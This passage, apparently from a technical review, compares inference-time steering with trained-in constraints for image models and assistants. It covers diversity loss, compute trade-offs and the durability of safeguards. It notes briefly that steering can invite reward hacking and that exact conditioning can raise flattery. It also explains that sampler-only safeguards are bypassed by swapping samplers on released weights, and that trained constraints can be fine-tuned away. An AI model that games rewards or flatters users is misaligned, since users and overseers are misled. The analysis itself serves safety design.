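DAS reached the same beauty score as DRaFT while keeping all of the base model's diversity. The results for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last saved versions before over-optimization began, so longer training would have made them worse. ImageReward scores varied widely across the three runs of each of these fine-tuning methods, but the loss of diversity was consistent.

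Lee and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which reinforcement learning measures KL divergence. The shared target isn't at fault, because it keeps every kind of picture in proportion to its tilted probability. A model that drops half of the target's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of only 0.69 nats in the direction reinforcement learning uses, but an infinite divergence in the other. Training can therefore settle on a few kinds of high-scoring picture with only a small divergence penalty.

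DAV measures the divergence in the other direction. It uses guidance and weighted candidates to find good pictures, trains the model to produce them, and repeats from the updated model. The finished model therefore needs no search. But each round adds to the tilt from earlier rounds. If every round were exact and used the same strength, ten rounds would multiply λ by ten. This accumulated tilt may be why DAV's diversity fell to 0.53. DAV-KL adds a penalty for leaving the original model, which recovers some of the diversity but lowers the beauty score somewhat.

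Searching again at inference raised DAV's beauty score further, from 8.04 to 9.18, with no further loss of diversity. ImageReward fell from 0.95 to 0.91, which is well within the variation between runs.

### What this means for aligning an assistant

The case for steering an assistant is that the developer can change its rules without retraining and check hard rules on every answer. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) calls steering an attractive alternative to fine-tuning because it leaves the base policy fixed. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) says that best-of-n performed competitively with reinforcement learning in earlier studies and can adapt as objectives change.

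Training a constraint in adds no delay at inference, works with any sampler, and keeps the behavior in place when someone else runs the weights.

Exact conditioning preserves the base model's knowledge, but it also preserves any bad habits that the constraint doesn't cover. Suppose 30% of an assistant's answers state a drug dose, another 20% flatter the user, and the remaining 50% do neither. If a rule forbids stating doses, exact conditioning removes the first group and leaves the ratio of flattering to plain answers at 20 to 50. Flattery therefore rises from 20% to 29% of answers. In general, conditioning can make a habit up to 1/p(C) times as common, where p(C) is the probability that the base model's output satisfies the constraint.

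Fine-tuning has the same limitation if it reaches the same target. To remove flattery, the developer has to name it in the reward or train on examples without it. In practice, fine-tuning also changes behavior it wasn't meant to change, because all behavior shares the same weights. In Cao and Borrelli's racing experiment, 88% to 95% of the change from the safety steps, measured by squared distance, occurred in situations that needed no correction. Such side effects might reduce an unwanted habit or damage a useful one.

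### When compliant answers are rare

Rejection sampling takes more compute per answer as compliant answers become rarer, while training takes a lot of compute once and then adds little or none per answer. Suppose a training run takes as much compute as generating ten million answers. If nine in ten ordinary answers comply, rejection sampling wastes one attempt for every nine accepted answers, so it uses less compute in total until the assistant has given 90 million answers. If one in ten complies, training uses less after about 1.1 million answers. At one in 435, the rate for the word "amazing" in Gemma-2B's passages, training uses less after about 23,000.

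Faster samplers change these figures. The sampler in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) learns when to accept a candidate and closely matches ideal rejection sampling with far fewer calls to the model. But its guarantee still involves a trade-off between accuracy and computation.

Rare compliance is also a problem for training. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes inference-time alignment as starting from a model that can already produce good answers by chance. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers has much the same requirement, since a model that never complies is never rewarded for it. Training can get around this with a graded reward that moves the model toward compliance gradually, or with compliant examples written by people or found by a search like DAV's.

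### Changing and checking the rules

Steering is more flexible when a rule is entirely new. *GrammarRL* requires a new training run for each new grammar, while a mask needs only the grammar itself. But training can cover a family of constraints that the developer can describe in advance. Christopher and colleagues tested CAFM on starting and boundary conditions that were absent from its training, and the trained robots can continue from any committed commands within their range of delays. An assistant that has learned to follow written instructions can likewise be given a new rule in its prompt, although this changes the base distribution and doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow the rule.

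Flexibility also has limits in steering, because each new reward model needs its own steering strength to avoid reward hacking.

Steering has its strongest advantage on hard rules. A parser can confirm that every answer is valid JSON, whereas training only makes invalid answers less frequent. Steering lacks this advantage on rules such as "do not manipulate the user", because it then relies on a learned score with the same kinds of error that reinforcement learning exploits.

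The advantages of trained constraints in speed and independence from the sampler are also limited. Training-time conditioning removed 27 milliseconds from the robot's response, and a distilled model avoids running a search for each picture. But at inference IMCD still computes constraint gradients, CAFM still projects, and *GrammarRL* still masks tokens. CAFM's training steps also take about 2.3 times as long as ordinary ones. IMCD's training depends on the sampler, because it uses the same fixed sequence of noise levels as generation.

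### When someone else runs the weights

A company that hosts its own model controls the sampling code, so customers can't switch off a mask or filter. If the company publishes the weights or someone steals them, whoever has them can load them into different software and sample from the base distribution. This bypasses any safeguard that exists only in the sampler, however faithful it is.

A trained constraint survives this only if it is in the weights that people receive. *GrammarRL* and IMCD freeze the original weights and store most of what they learn in *adapters*, small sets of extra weights. Anyone who has the original weights can run them without the adapters. A developer can avoid this by merging the adapters into the weights before publishing them, but IMCD and *GrammarRL* would still lose the part of the constraint they apply during sampling.

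People who have a model's weights can fine-tune away even a constraint that is fully in them, but this takes training data, computation and some skill. Removing a steering method takes only a different sampler, so training is the more durable safeguard for open models. A hosted model can use both, with training to make violations rare and a check at inference to catch those that remain.
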